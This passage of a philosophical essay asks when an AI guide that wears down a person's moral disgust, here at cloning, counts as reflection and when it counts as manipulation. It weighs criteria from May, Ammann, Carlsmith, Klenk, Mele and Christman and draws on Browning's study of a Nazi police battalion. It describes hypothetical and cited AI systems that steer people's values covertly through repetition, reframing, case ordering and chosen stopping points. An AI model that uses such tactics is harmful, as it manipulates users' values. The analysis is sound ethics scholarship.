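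May compares this influence to fatigue, which can also make judgments a little harsher. He borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence, what a speaker knows about her language, and performance, how she uses it on a given occasion. A tired speaker may make a grammatical slip despite knowing the rule. May argues that disgust likewise produces "performance errors" in moral judgment and isn't part of our moral understanding. Beliefs about harm have much larger effects. In a study by Fiery Cushman, a welder named Jenny burns her partner's hand, and the average judgment moved from near one end of the scale to near the other depending on whether she knew and intended that this would happen.

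There is also some evidence that disgust follows moral judgment. People who give up meat for moral reasons find it more disgusting than those who give it up for their health, apparently not because they were more easily disgusted to begin with. Americans seem to have become more disgusted by cigarettes after coming to see smoking as morally questionable. May also cites two studies of brain activity in which people seemed to reach the moral judgment before processing what was disgusting, though he cautions that both came from one laboratory.

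If May is right, a guide would not change the woman's verdict much by wearing down her revulsion. If she came to favour cloning, we should look for the cause in the biology she learned or in the guide's influence over her. It would also be harder to conclude anything from the fading of her revulsion. A vegetarian who works in a butcher's shop for a year may stop finding meat disgusting, but if her disgust resulted from her view about killing animals, losing the disgust gives her no reason to revise that view.

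May's evidence has a gap, however. Nearly all of these experiments concern disgust at something irrelevant, such as a bad smell, whereas Kass was writing about revulsion at cloning itself. Researchers use smells because they can't easily induce that revulsion without also drawing attention to facts about cloning. A weak effect of irrelevant disgust doesn't rule out a stronger effect of disgust at the act, at least for people who, like Kass, say they rely on it. May grants that such people might exist, but replies that Kass's argument appeals to the repugnance of humankind in general.

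Most defenders of disgust claim less than Kass does. John Kekes thinks it marks violations that threaten civilized life. William Miller associates it chiefly with cruelty, betrayal and hypocrisy. Dan Kahan wants liberals to use it against racism and sexism, so the defence is not only conservative. Alexandra Plakias argues that disgust is morally relevant in some circumstances, and Victor Kumar argues that it can be a fitting response to foul acts. These views are compatible with most of what the critics say about disgust at strange foods, strangers and new technologies.

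May himself allows disgust a modest role in directing attention. If an employee spits in his boss's coffee, a witness's disgust may help her notice the risk of illness. A person who felt no disgust might fail to appreciate how seeing someone disembowelled affects a child. May compares the feeling to a phone on which someone learns that sharing needles spreads disease. The phone supplies a relevant fact but plays no part in deciding what is wrong. Still, someone who threw the phone away would lose the facts she could have learned from it. Similarly, a guide that removed a person's disgust before asking what had prompted it could deprive her of useful facts.

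The argument from unreliability also doesn't show that an act is permissible when disgust at it fades. By Bayes' rule, disgust is evidence that an act is wrong only if people are more likely to feel it when the act is wrong than when it isn't. Suppose that 40% of people feel disgust at a new technology whether or not it is wrong. The likelihood ratio is then 0.4/0.4 = 1, so learning that someone is disgusted should leave the odds unchanged. The ratio for the absence of disgust is 0.6/0.6, which is also 1. A critic who thinks disgust is worthless as evidence can therefore tell the woman that she has lost no evidence, but must also accept that her new calm doesn't show cloning to be permissible and that she should judge it by her other reasons.

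These ratios may also differ between subjects. Disgust could be nearly useless as evidence about reproductive technology but quite good evidence about cruelty that a person is watching or taking part in. An average over all subjects would then understate the value of the guard's revulsion as evidence.

### Men who got used to killing

The historian Christopher Browning studied a real version of the guard's case in *Ordinary Men* (1992). Reserve Police Battalion 101 was a German unit of about 500 men, many of them middle-aged and from working-class Hamburg. In July 1942 it received orders to shoot most of the Jews in the Polish village of Józefów. The commander offered to excuse older men who did not feel up to it, and about a dozen accepted. Others asked to stop after the shooting began, or slipped away. The rest killed about 1,500 people that day, mostly women, children and the elderly,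 at such close range that blood and bone fragments covered their uniforms.

Many of the men came back shaken and drank heavily. Most of those who had stopped shooting later said they did so because they found it physically revolting, and few mentioned a moral or political principle. In the following months the killing became routine, and some of the men joked about it at meals. By the end of 1943, on Browning's count, the battalion had shot at least 38,000 people and put another 45,000 on trains to the death camp at Treblinka.

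Brandt could fairly say that this case doesn't meet the conditions of his test. The men had orders, comrades who expected them to take part, years of propaganda and plenty of alcohol, and his test excludes much of that. But they also faced the facts of what they were doing repeatedly and extremely vividly, and their revulsion faded. No one thinks they had discovered that the revulsion was mistaken. Brandt's defenders would have to show that it would have survived the repetition without those other influences, and what psychologists know about habituation gives little reason to be confident that it would.

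The case is less favourable to disgust than it first appears, though. Browning's critic Daniel Goldhagen argued that the gore sickened the men but that they had no moral objection to the killing. He compared them to medical students who are shaken by their first sight of blood but think their work admirable. Browning disagreed with him about how far antisemitism explained the killing. The men's own accounts can't easily settle what they felt, because most come from interrogations in the 1960s, when the men had reason to be careful about what they admitted. If Goldhagen was right, their disgust resembled that of Rozin's students, and its fading didn't change their moral views.

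The change in the battalion's work after Józefów supports part of this interpretation. Commanders gave much of the later shooting to auxiliaries recruited from Soviet territory, while the Germans cleared ghettos and loaded trains. Browning thinks the men found this much easier to bear, although the people on the trains were also going to their deaths. Their disgust seems to have depended on how close they were to the killing, so it did little to warn them that deporting 45,000 people was wrong.

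Even if disgust is a poor detector of wrongdoing in general, it led some men at Józefów to stop shooting when very little else did. If a man had no other objection, losing his disgust removed perhaps the only thing that might have made him stop.

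## Which features of the process separate reflection from manipulation?

Brandt's test gave the wrong answer about the prison guard because it depended only on whether his revulsion survived, not on what made it fade. If we judge the process directly instead, someone who thinks cloning is monstrous and someone who thinks it is harmless might still agree about whether the guide treated the woman fairly.

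The researcher Nora Ammann calls the general issue the value change problem. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, she argues from three premises: human values are malleable, some changes in them are legitimate and others aren't, and AI systems are increasingly able to affect how they change. Designers can therefore fail by building systems that change people's values illegitimately or that prevent legitimate changes. A guide that protected every value a person now holds would prevent legitimate changes, because it would leave the woman with her false picture of cloning. Ammann's workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, treats both failures as risks that already exist and will grow as AI systems become more capable.

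Ammann takes the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes institutions' procedures. A properly elected government can pass bad laws and still be legitimate. In the same way, a legitimate change could leave the woman with a mistaken view of cloning. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several criteria for a fair process. We can test them on three things the guide did: it showed her photographs night after night, it said "later-born twin" instead of "clone", and it began with in vitro fertilization and ended with cloning.

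### Would any message have worked?

Carlsmith suggests in *On the limits of idealized values* that a process of persuasion is less legitimate if it would have worked whatever its content, a criterion he credits to a discussion with Carl Shulman. He imagines Bob, a fiery orator who can convince people of anything. A listener who leaves Bob's speech devoted to a cause would have left devoted to the opposite cause if Bob had preferred it.

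We apply the criterion by keeping the method and changing the message. The nightly photographs do badly on this test, because repetition would probably make the woman calmer about almost anything the guide chose to show her. In Effron's experiments, it softened judgments of many kinds of wrongdoing. Repetition is less flexible than Bob, since it tends to make an act seem milder and rarely makes one seem worse. But we still have enough reason to be suspicious of it, because the guide could also have used it to calm her about beatings.

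Reframing only partly separates reflection from manipulation. People can give almost any act a gentle name, as the guard's superiors did with "physical correction". But calling a clone a "later-born twin" also corrects a mistake, which it can do only because a clone really would share an older person's genes.

The guide's choice of order is suspect if the same cases in the opposite order would have led the woman to reject cloning, because the cases would not have determined her conclusion by themselves.

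Carlsmith himself points out that people become attached to their families and home towns in much this way. A woman who grew up in Leeds would have loved Lyon if she had grown up there, but nobody thinks her parents brainwashed her. One reply is that loving Leeds doesn't commit her to any claim about Lyon, so she can admit that she would have loved another town and go on loving her own. A verdict on cloning is a claim, and a claim is harder to maintain after learning that the same method would have produced the opposite one. Disgust falls somewhere between the two, because it is a feeling, like love of a town, but often seems to the person who has it like the perception of something foul.

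The criterion also misses influences that do harm because of their content. The novel that turns altruists into egoists would not have that effect if its words were different. Carlsmith's other example is a machine that induces bliss. People who spend time in it regularly come to think such time is the highest good, because their brains receive very strong reward signals of the same kind as those from travel, good food or love. A machine that induced boredom would not have this effect, so the effect depends on what the machine provides, yet many people would call the result an addiction.

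Content-independence could also trouble a subjectivist, who thinks there are no independent truths about value. Carlsmith notes that she can't make the usual objection to Bob, that his success has nothing to do with whether he is right. But she could still object that if any message would have worked, her new value reflects Bob's choice and almost nothing about her.

### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that manipulation is hidden influence. By their definition, quoted in Klenk's *(Online) manipulation* (2021), influence is hidden when people aren't conscious of it and couldn't easily become conscious of it if they tried to understand what was affecting their decision.

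Hidden influence doesn't require lies. In one example, a man's friends know that he shouldn't drink and that he worries about his weight. Without telling him why, they post articles about the calories in alcohol where he is likely to see them, and he stays sober that evening. He would agree that he made the better choice, but he would feel manipulated if he discovered the plan.

On this view, Teng and colleagues' chatbot manipulated people, because it was instructed never to reveal which way it was leading the conversation. Whether the guide manipulated the woman depends on what she knew. She saw every photograph, but she may not have known that seeing them so often would dull her reaction. She heard "later-born twin" but may not have noticed that the guide had stopped saying "clone". She knew that in vitro fertilization came first, but perhaps not why.

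Suppose the guide had told her all this on the first evening, including that the photographs would probably make cloning less disgusting to her whatever she concluded about it. People with spider phobia begin treatment knowing much the same thing, and nobody accuses their therapists of manipulation. The warning might even protect her judgment. Effron found that repetition stopped softening people's verdicts when he told them to rely on reason, so a woman who knew that the photographs were reducing her disgust might be able to disregard that change when she judged cloning.

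However, a warning doesn't stop the disgust from fading. Klenk gives several examples of influence that works on people who recognize it. Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising, starts to see advertisements for baby products as she approaches thirty. She knows why they appear and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Marianne believes that her Twitter feed favours posts designed to make her angry, and she gets angry anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists continual nagging among tactics that could reasonably be called manipulation, and people notice when they are being nagged. If the prison told the guard that hours of footage would deaden him and then showed him the footage, it would still deaden him, even though he understood what was happening.

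Those who think manipulation must be hidden would classify such cases as persuasion by bad reasons if people could have resisted the influence they knew about, and as coercion if they couldn't. Neither description fits the guard well, because the footage doesn't give him even a bad reason to approve of beatings, and it doesn't work by threatening him. Even if manipulation must be hidden, it follows only that a change can be objectionable without being manipulation.

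There is nothing wrong with disclosed habituation when someone only wants to be rid of a feeling, as the reluctant water drinker does. But it is no better than undisclosed habituation for finding out whether cloning is wrong, because a warning doesn't make the fortieth photograph more relevant to that question.

Klenk also objects that Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum count an influence as manipulation only if its target fails to notice it. On their account, if two women spent identical weeks with the guide and only one noticed its influence, it manipulated only the other. Klenk thinks this makes the wrong depend on the victim's reaction instead of the manipulator's conduct, and would encourage governments to educate the public when they should be restraining manipulators. This seems a serious flaw if we want to know what the guide did wrong, but it matters less if we want to know what happened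 to the woman, since noticing an influence gives her a chance to do something about it.

### Going around a person's judgment

The philosopher Alfred Mele focuses on whether a change bypasses a person's capacities for controlling their own mental life, meaning that it comes about without the use of those capacities. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* cites his 1995 book for three of them, the capacities to critically assess, endorse and sustain one's values. In Mele's best-known example, a dean wants an easygoing philosopher, Beth, to work as hard as her colleague Ann, and hires brainwashers to give her Ann's values while she sleeps. Beth ends up as devoted to her work as Ann, but unlike Ann, she had no part in becoming so.

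A change can bypass someone's judgment without anybody intending it. Gabriel De Marco discusses cases in which a natural force produces the same change a manipulator would have. The prison guard is a realistic example, because his job could wear away his disgust even if nobody had planned it. Either way, reflection would not have caused the loss, which suggests that the presence of a manipulator is not what matters most.

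Habituation is a clear case of bypassing, but extinction is not, because it depends on the person learning something about the thing itself. Reframing directs attention, so it can either help a person assess a thing or keep her from doing so. The woman can properly assess the phrase "later-born twin" if she also keeps in mind what it omits.

The order of the cases bypasses a person's judgment if it works through anchoring, but not if the person learns from a counterexample. The trolley experiments can't show which of these happened.

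All of this assumes that weighing reasons differs from merely feeling something. But an emotion can itself be a response to reasons. If every appeal to emotion bypassed judgment, the interviews with infertile couples would be as suspect as the photographs. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) examines Robert Noggle's view that emotions should be appropriate to the situation, just as beliefs should be true. For Noggle, an appropriate emotion draws attention to whatever is most important in the situation. Sympathy for a couple who can't have a child seems appropriate in this sense, and someone who felt none might overlook a consideration in favour of cloning.

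We can check whether a feeling responds to reasons by asking whether it would change if the relevant facts changed. If the guard learned that a beating was a rehearsal between two actors, most of his revulsion would go away, though he might still wince at the fake blood. The water drinker feels the same disgust whether the water is dirty or clean. The guard's revulsion therefore responds to something that matters, while hers no longer does. Deadening the guard's revulsion is worse than ordinary bypassing because it removes one of the ways he recognizes cruelty. The woman's revulsion at cloning probably responds to reasons only in part. Some of it should disappear when she learns that clones wouldn't be copies grown to order, and the guide could find out how much by correcting that mistake before showing her any photographs.

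Noggle measures manipulation against the influencer's own standards rather than using a test like this one, because he doubts that there is any objective standard for appropriate emotion. Reasonable people disagree, for example, about whether a situation calls for anger or mere annoyance. On his theory, an influencer manipulates someone by intentionally moving her beliefs, desires or emotions away from what the influencer considers ideal for her.

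Noggle's theory implies that a racist who sincerely believes people ought to feel racial fear doesn't manipulate them by stirring it up, and Noggle accepts this. Werner adds the case of Egon, who thinks other people are in their ideal condition whenever they are serving him. Under the theory, Egon could never manipulate anyone for his own benefit. An AI guide also wouldn't count as manipulative if its designers sincerely regarded all disgust at new technology as a mistake. Werner argues that the theory must take into account whether the influencer's beliefs are valid, and must also cover how far the influencer has to try to see things from the other person's side.

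A common objection to Mele's criterion is that bypassing happens all the time. People pick up tastes from their friends and prejudices from their parents without assessing either. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* accepts that many daily influences may work this way, but notes that philosophers who stress bypassing needn't say it always removes responsibility for a person's later actions. Guided reflection requires only the narrower claim that if a change bypassed the woman's judgment, it gives her no reason to think her old view was wrong, even if she decides to keep the new one.

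### Indifference to reasons

A persuader can engage people's judgment fully and still seem to be using them. Moti Gorin describes a politician who offers voters rational arguments only because she thinks arguments are the most effective way to win. She would shout instead if shouting worked better. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) thinks she still seems manipulative and offers a theory to explain why.

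In the 2021 version of Klenk's account, someone aims to manipulate a person if and only if he aims to get her to do, think or feel something by some method and disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she may have for doing, thinking or feeling it. Klenk originally called this disregard carelessness, but he now prefers "indifference" because manipulators often plan very carefully. His *Interpersonal Manipulation* presents the same idea as a kind of negligence, emphasizing what manipulators fail to do instead of what they intend.

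Klenk's theory suits AI systems because it doesn't require them to have intentions. The function of a video site's recommendation system is to keep people watching. It picks the next video without regard to whether the video gives the viewer a reason to watch, and for Klenk this is enough to make its influence manipulative. The same would be true of an AI guide trained to lower people's disgust scores by whatever method worked.

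On this criterion, whether a technique is good or bad depends on why the guide chose it. One photograph of a cloned sheep beside ordinary sheep might show the woman that cloned animals can look healthy. The fortieth photograph of the same sheep shows her nothing new, so the guide presumably included it for its effect. The guide might say "later-born twin" to correct a mistake, or because the phrase lowers her resistance. The guide might begin with in vitro fertilization because it, like cloning, involves placing an embryo in a womb, or because the woman already accepts in vitro fertilization.

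Klenk suggests comparing the method someone used with the one they would have chosen if they had aimed to reveal reasons. A guide with that aim would probably have used both "clone" and "later-born twin", and would have mentioned that someone chose the child's genes.

Under Klenk's theory, many people are manipulators. Parents often get small children to do things without trying to show them why, and officials who rearrange a cafeteria so that diners take more fruit may not care whether anyone learns about nutrition. Klenk accepts that both are manipulating. He thinks manipulation is often permissible, at least with young children, so we can't use his definition alone to decide which changes are legitimate. He also acknowledges the risk of classifying too many generative AI systems as manipulative.

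Gorin's politician is a harder case, because if her voters recognize that her arguments are good and vote for her because of them, it isn't obvious what they have lost. One answer is that they were lucky, since an indifferent persuader uses good arguments only while they support what she wants, and has no reason to mention good arguments on the other side. Nobody could discover this selectiveness by examining any one of her arguments.

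A guide that isn't indifferent can also go wrong. It might choose every hour of the guard's footage solely to help him understand what a beating does to a person, and still deaden him. The experiments on moral advice also suggest that giving someone good reasons doesn't ensure that those reasons are what change their mind. Klenk himself says that his theory covers manipulative action and doesn't explain what it is to be manipulated.

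### Self-determination

Ammann proposes that legitimacy depends on how far the person determines the process herself, and how far she can still correct its course by slowing, stopping or redirecting it. Ammann introduces the idea with an example of two people who come to love jazz.

Daniel falls asleep at a concert that his friend adores. He suspects the music has some value he can't yet hear, so he spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts, until he loves it too. Ammann, borrowing a term from the philosopher Agnes Callard, says Daniel acts on proleptic reasons, which are based on a value he doesn't yet fully grasp. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz. The cult uses psychological pressure and drugs to make all its members love jazz, and she comes to love it.

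Daniel and Elsa end up with the same taste, so our different reactions to them must come from something other than the result. But the pair doesn't show that self-determination is the feature that matters, because the cult also does badly on the other criteria. Its drugs bypass Elsa's judgment, it seems indifferent to whether she hears anything good in the music, and it could presumably have used the same techniques to make her love marching bands.

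In Ammann's third case, Finley has no particular opinion of jazz until a recommendation system starts showing Finley videos about the joys of jazz. Within weeks, Finley is obsessed. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but the system serves its owner's interests and may exploit compulsive habits. Ammann considers the case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

Of the guide's three techniques, reframing is the easiest for the woman to reverse, since she can go back to saying "clone". She can ask in advance for a different order of cases, but she can't undo having heard them in the first one. Exposure causes a more serious problem, because it weakens the disgust that would often make someone stop. On the second evening, the guard may switch off the footage because it sickens him. On the thirtieth, he is just as free to switch it off but has lost his main motive for doing so. A break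 of several weeks might restore some of his disgust, since dulled reactions can recover with time. A guide designed to preserve people's ability to turn back would therefore have to schedule such breaks as well as provide a button that ends the session.

A person can also harden himself deliberately. Suppose the guard is tired of feeling sick in front of his colleagues and decides to watch the footage every night to get over it. He controls the whole process and could stop at any time, but he hasn't discovered that the beatings are acceptable.

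His method is uncomfortably close to Daniel's, because weeks of listening to jazz are also repeated exposure. The difference seems to be that Daniel wanted to find out whether the music had something to offer and could have concluded that it didn't, while the guard only wanted the feeling to go away. If so, self-determination makes a change legitimate as reflection only when the person is open to more than one result.

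Some changes seem legitimate although nobody steers them. Parenthood and grief both alter what people care about, and neither comes with a way to stop halfway. It can also be sensible to commit oneself, as when someone crosses a rope bridge on which turning around would be dangerous. Ammann admits that her criterion would forbid some changes that most people would welcome, such as pressing a button that turned everyone in the world against war. She prefers to accept that cost because she thinks abandoning legitimacy would risk much worse. She also describes the proposal as a starting point and expects cases from parenting and education to test it. (How much weight a person's approval should have, before the change or after it, is a further question.)

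### Fair steps on a chosen route

Most of these criteria are easiest to apply to one intervention at a time. Suppose the guide does nothing objectionable on any evening. It says only true things, explains what each photograph is for, mentions the details that its phrases omit, and lets the woman stop when she likes. It could still have chosen the whole series because of how she would feel by the end.

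The choice of when to stop is enough to do this. Imagine that the woman is so evenly divided about cloning that, after each evening's balanced discussion, she is equally likely to lean either way, whatever she thought the night before. The guide intends to end the sessions on the first evening when she leans in favour. The chance that such an evening comes within the first five is

1 − (1/2)⁵ = 31/32,

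or about 97%. None of the five discussions favoured cloning, but the guide was almost certain to get the answer it wanted.

Choosing the order could be just as effective. Six cases can be arranged in 720 orders. Suppose only 18 of these would leave the woman at ease with cloning. A guide that picked an order at random would choose one of them once in 40 attempts on average, while a guide that could predict her reactions perfectly would find one every time, using the same six cases.

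Nobody has shown that an AI system can predict people nearly this well. But after several weeks a guide would have seen how the woman reacted to dozens of cases, and it wouldn't need perfect predictions to do much better than chance.

The woman's complaint would then be about the series, so the criteria have to apply to it as a whole. Could the guide have used the same material to lead her to the opposite view? Did it tell her why it had chosen this order and this stopping point? Would it have chosen the same order and stopping point if it had only wanted her to see the reasons on both sides? Teng and colleagues' chatbot shows why these questions are needed, because each point it raised could be fair while the selection was slanted. Formal versions of the criteria for AI systems would also have to cover whole series.

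Choosing a route because of where it leads isn't always wrong, though, since good teachers do it. A geometry teacher arranges her lessons so that the class will end up accepting Pythagoras' theorem. This is acceptable because a pupil who understood the same material in another order would also reach the theorem, perhaps more slowly, so her choice affects how easily the pupils get there. But if another equally fair route would have left the woman opposed to cloning, then the guide's choice decided what she came to believe. The more the result depends on the route, the more it matters who chose the route and why.

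A fair process can also contain unfair parts. In a criminal trial, the prosecution and the defence each leave out whatever hurts their case. A juror who heard only one side could rightly complain, but hearing both can be a reasonable way to reach a verdict. Similarly, it could be fair for the guide to spend one evening making the best case for cloning, in the warmest language it could find, if it spent another making the best case against. Someone would still have to choose which case came first, and the order could affect the person's conclusion.

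The table applies the five criteria to the woman's six weeks.

| Criterion | Repeated photographs | "Later-born twin" | In vitro fertilization first, cloning last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would any message have worked? | Suspect, because repetition can calm people about almost anything | Mixed, because almost any act can have a gentle name, but this one also corrects a mistake | Suspect if the same cases in another order would have led her elsewhere |
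| Was the influence hidden? | Yes, unless she knew that repetition would dull her disgust | Yes, if she couldn't easily have noticed what the phrase omits | Yes, if the guide concealed why it chose the order |
| Did it bypass her judgment? | Yes, except where she learned something from what she saw | No, if she also considered the omitted detail | No if an earlier case gave her a reason, yes if she merely stayed close to her earlier answer |
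| Was the guide indifferent to her reasons? | Probably, once further photographs showed her nothing new | Depends on whether it chose the phrase to inform her or to calm her | Depends on whether it chose the order to explain cloning or to lower her resistance |
| Could she correct the course? | Less and less, as she lost the disgust that might have made her stop | Yes, by going back to the old word | Only partly, because she couldn't hear the cases afresh |

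## Can the person's own approval settle whether a change was legitimate?

When the five criteria give mixed results, as they often do, the woman's own approval may not settle whether the guide treated her fairly. She could give it before the sessions, after them, or on learning how the guide had changed her, and she might approve at one of these points and object at another. Still, if she is content with how she came to be at ease with cloning, other people's objections may seem presumptuous.

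### Being glad afterwards

On the last evening, the woman says she is glad that cloning no longer revolts her. After watching hundreds of hours of footage, the prison guard could say much the same about beatings. He no longer feels sick in front of his colleagues, and he thinks he used to be soft.

Carlsmith explains in *On the limits of idealized values* why this kind of approval is weak evidence that a change was legitimate. People judge the process that changed them by the values it gave them, so they usually approve of it. Someone who could brainwash a person into caring only about paperclips could probably also get that person to describe the brainwashing as "seeing the light". If later approval were enough to make a change legitimate, a huge variety of procedures would qualify, including ones with almost no connection to what the person cares about now.

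Nobody has to instil the guard's approval of the change separately. His revulsion at beatings would have made him regret becoming indifferent to them, so without it he feels no regret.

If nearly everyone ends up glad after a change, regret is generally more informative than gladness about how the change came about. Suppose that 95% of people are glad after a change that came from good reasons, and 85% are glad after an engineered one. The likelihood ratio for gladness is 0.95/0.85, or about 1.1, so learning that someone is glad should hardly affect our opinion of the process. The ratio for regret is 0.05/0.15, or one third, so learning that someone regrets the change should triple the odds that it was engineered.

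A related problem arises for nudges, which steer people toward an option while leaving them free to choose another, as when an employer enrols staff in a pension unless they opt out. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) says this standard is clear when people already want something and the nudge helps them get it, or when they lack the self-control to do what they want. The reluctant water drinker is in roughly that position. Sunstein considers the standard ambiguous when people would be content with the results of any of several nudges, or when the nudge itself shapes what they later prefer.

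*As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) finds the same ambiguity in life-changing decisions where people might be happy with either choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* discusses parents who must decide whether a deaf child should have a cochlear implant, ideally before the child is three. A child who grows up hearing and one who grows up in a deaf community may both be glad of their life, so neither one's gladness shows that the parents made the better choice. Similarly, if the guide could have led the woman to firm opposition to cloning and left her just as glad, her gladness isn't evidence in favour of the way it did guide her.

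People may also be glad of a result without endorsing the decision that led to it. A mother can be glad that her son exists and still think she had him too young. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, discusses the objection that this gladness makes parents unreliable advisers about whether to have children. If the guide asked the woman only whether she was happy with how she felt now, it would not learn what she thought of the six weeks.

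Sometimes people are glad of a change because it makes their situation easier to bear. In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable to explain adaptive preferences, in which people unknowingly adjust what they want to what they can get. The guard can't stop the beatings and may not be able to afford to quit, so it suits him not to mind them. If he moved to a prison where nobody beat the prisoners and his revulsion came back, we would have reason to think he had adapted to his job rather than learned anything about beatings.

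### Consent beforehand

Consent given on the first evening has an advantage over later approval because the guide has not yet spent six weeks influencing the person. It is most convincing from someone like the water drinker, who wants to be rid of a disgust that resembles a phobia. Losing it would not commit her to any new moral view, and she can decide for herself whether a month of unpleasant exercises is worth it.

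A person's consent can justify a method that would otherwise be suspect. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), the philosopher John Christman remarks that for any process that supposedly destroys autonomy, he can imagine someone who autonomously wants to form her choices that way. A trainee surgeon who faints at the sight of blood might sensibly ask for hypnosis, using her judgment to choose a method that bypasses it.

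But consenting to a goal doesn't mean consenting to every method of reaching it. The water drinker might accept exposure and refuse hypnosis. Someone who consents to a method also hasn't consented to everything that results from it. The woman might agree to look at photographs of cloned animals to learn about cloning, without agreeing to become calmer about it.

The guard, as first described, regards his revulsion as part of his character and would refuse to let anyone remove it. Now suppose he is ashamed of it and asks the guide to harden him. A theory that treats his wishes about himself as decisive would have to accept this request. Carlsmith asks why such wishes should have priority. When Harriet wants her co-worker to suffer and also wishes she didn't want that, we readily side with the wish about herself. But both are only desires, and being about the other desire doesn't obviously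 give that wish more authority. We may side with it only because it is kinder, and in the ashamed guard's case the revulsion is kinder than the wish to lose it.

A person's reactions can also reveal his feelings more accurately than his own description of them. Christman illustrates this in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* with Thomas Hardy's novel *Jude the Obscure*. Jude loves his cousin Sue but is still married to Arabella, and because of his strict Christian upbringing he describes his love as a friend's concern. He breaks into cold sweats at the thought of Sue leaving. If Jude asked a guide to rid him of these sweats, he would be asking it to remove the best evidence he had of what he felt. The ashamed guard may be making a similar mistake if he takes his nausea for weakness when it is mostly pity.

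Many people are divided about what they want. The woman might be embarrassed by her revulsion when she talks to her sister, a fertility doctor, but trust it when she is alone. Reflection may not settle which attitude to keep, because she would have to choose a way of reflecting, and she may be divided about that too. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that disagrees about the best voting procedure to vote on it using the best procedure. He adds that a person's choice of procedure could depend on the weather, or on what she had for breakfast. A guide that knew the woman's answer depended on her circumstances could get her consent by asking just after her sister's visit. It would do better to ask her on several days and, if her answers differed, to begin with steps she could reverse.

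People can also be wrong about which procedures to trust. Some would happily look at a pattern of pixels that reprogrammed them. Others would choose a procedure that fixed their beliefs early and kept them ignorant for good. The woman could do this under CEV's clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", by protecting her false picture of cloning. If a person's present wishes about procedures are final, nobody can call these choices mistakes. Carlsmith thinks we don't treat such wishes as final. Someone who learns that her favourite way of reflecting would make her give up something she cherishes may reasonably start to doubt that method.

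The guide could try to avoid relying on a single early decision by asking for consent every evening. A reader's comment on Carlsmith's essay suggests something like this, an idealization made of "little baby steps each of which ratifies the next", though its writer expects the approach to run into hard questions once it has dealt with the most obvious problems. Another difficulty is that small steps add up. If the woman's disgust fell by 2% each evening and she found each change too small to mind, after 42 evenings she would have

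0.98⁴² ≈ 0.43

of it left. She would have lost more than half of her disgust without ever agreeing to lose more than a fiftieth of it. She could guard against this on the first evening by asking the guide to compare her with how she was at the start, and to stop if the total change passed a limit she had set.

### When the earlier and later selves disagree

The guard who treasures his revulsion would refuse to watch the footage on the first night but be glad at the end that he had seen it. It isn't obvious that either attitude should override the other. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit a fortune and fears that it will change him. He tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should regard him as having ceased to exist. The guard could similarly tell his wife that if he ever stops minding the beatings, she shouldn't believe that he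 has learned something.

His instruction seems wise, but someone with a prejudice could leave the same instruction about losing that prejudice. We might respect the guard's request because it concerns something central to who he is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, experiments by Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols suggest that people regard moral traits as among the most central parts of a person. That would explain why a guard who no longer minds cruelty seems like a different person, while a woman who can now drink recycled water does not. But a trait's centrality doesn't show that the earlier self is right, since a bigot's prejudice may be central to him too.

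L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience shows why neither the earlier nor the later self is an ideal judge. Such experiences (her main example is becoming a parent) teach people something they could not have known beforehand and change what they care about most. A person therefore lacks some of the information she needs to consent before the change, and once she has it, she judges it by new values. Critics reply that people can learn a good deal in advance from similar experiences or from what others tell them. This seems especially plausible for disgust, because nearly everyone has got over some revulsion and remembers what that was like.

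Richard Pettigrew proposes weighing the preferences of a person's past, present and future selves together. Suppose the guard has his revulsion for 30 years and then lives another 40 without it. If every year has equal weight, and keeping the revulsion scores +1 for each year in which he would want to keep it and −1 for each year in which he wouldn't, the total is 30 − 40 = −10. Under this scoring, the guard should let the revulsion go. But the later selves have those preferences only because the guide hardened him, and if the guide had hardened him at 20, the total would have been even lower. Pettigrew's method allows other weights, which could prevent this, but someone would have to justify them. Paul objects that the method treats a person's future selves like other people whose interests need balancing.

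### Approval after learning the history

Christman proposes that a person is not autonomous with respect to a trait if learning how she developed it would make her disavow it. In his example, a woman devoted to revolutionary politics discovers that she has stayed devoted only because kidnappers once tortured her, a memory she had suppressed. Her devotion was not autonomous if this discovery would make her disavow it.

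Christman's condition concerns the woman's attitude to the trait in light of its history, not her attitude to the history itself. A man may think his parents were too strict and still accept the person he became. Likewise, the woman might resent learning that the guide used the photographs to wear down her disgust, but still keep her new view of cloning because of the biology. She would then meet the condition and still have a complaint about the guide. The condition therefore helps show whether she can accept her new view as her own, but a change can meet it without being legitimate.

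The hardened guard is a more serious problem. His wife tells him that the footage deadened him, and he shrugs. Christman requires that nothing distort a person's reflection so much that it guarantees a particular answer. His examples are drugs, intimidation and a severely restricted education. In *Autonomy and Personal History*, he also warns that conditioning can be so fierce that people still identify with their desires after learning where those desires came from. The guard's deadness might count as a distortion. But he can concentrate, he knows the facts, and nobody is threatening him. To call his reflection distorted, we would have to claim that a man who feels nothing about beatings is badly placed to judge whether he should feel something. That claim is plausible, but we can't establish it by asking him.

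Christman's original condition, quoted in Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993), works better here. It depends on whether the person resisted the development of a desire, or would have resisted if he had paid attention to it. Applied to the loss of a revulsion, it gives weight to what the guard would have said on the second night, when the footage still sickened him. But it doesn't specify how much weight, and by the thirtieth night he would no longer have resisted.

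The condition may also be too weak. In *Autonomous by default*, Quante (2012) points out that Christman sometimes speaks of alienation from a trait and sometimes of deep alienation, in which a person is so divided that she can't present a settled sense of herself to others. If only deep alienation counts, the woman could be seriously uneasy about what the guide had done to her views and still meet the condition.

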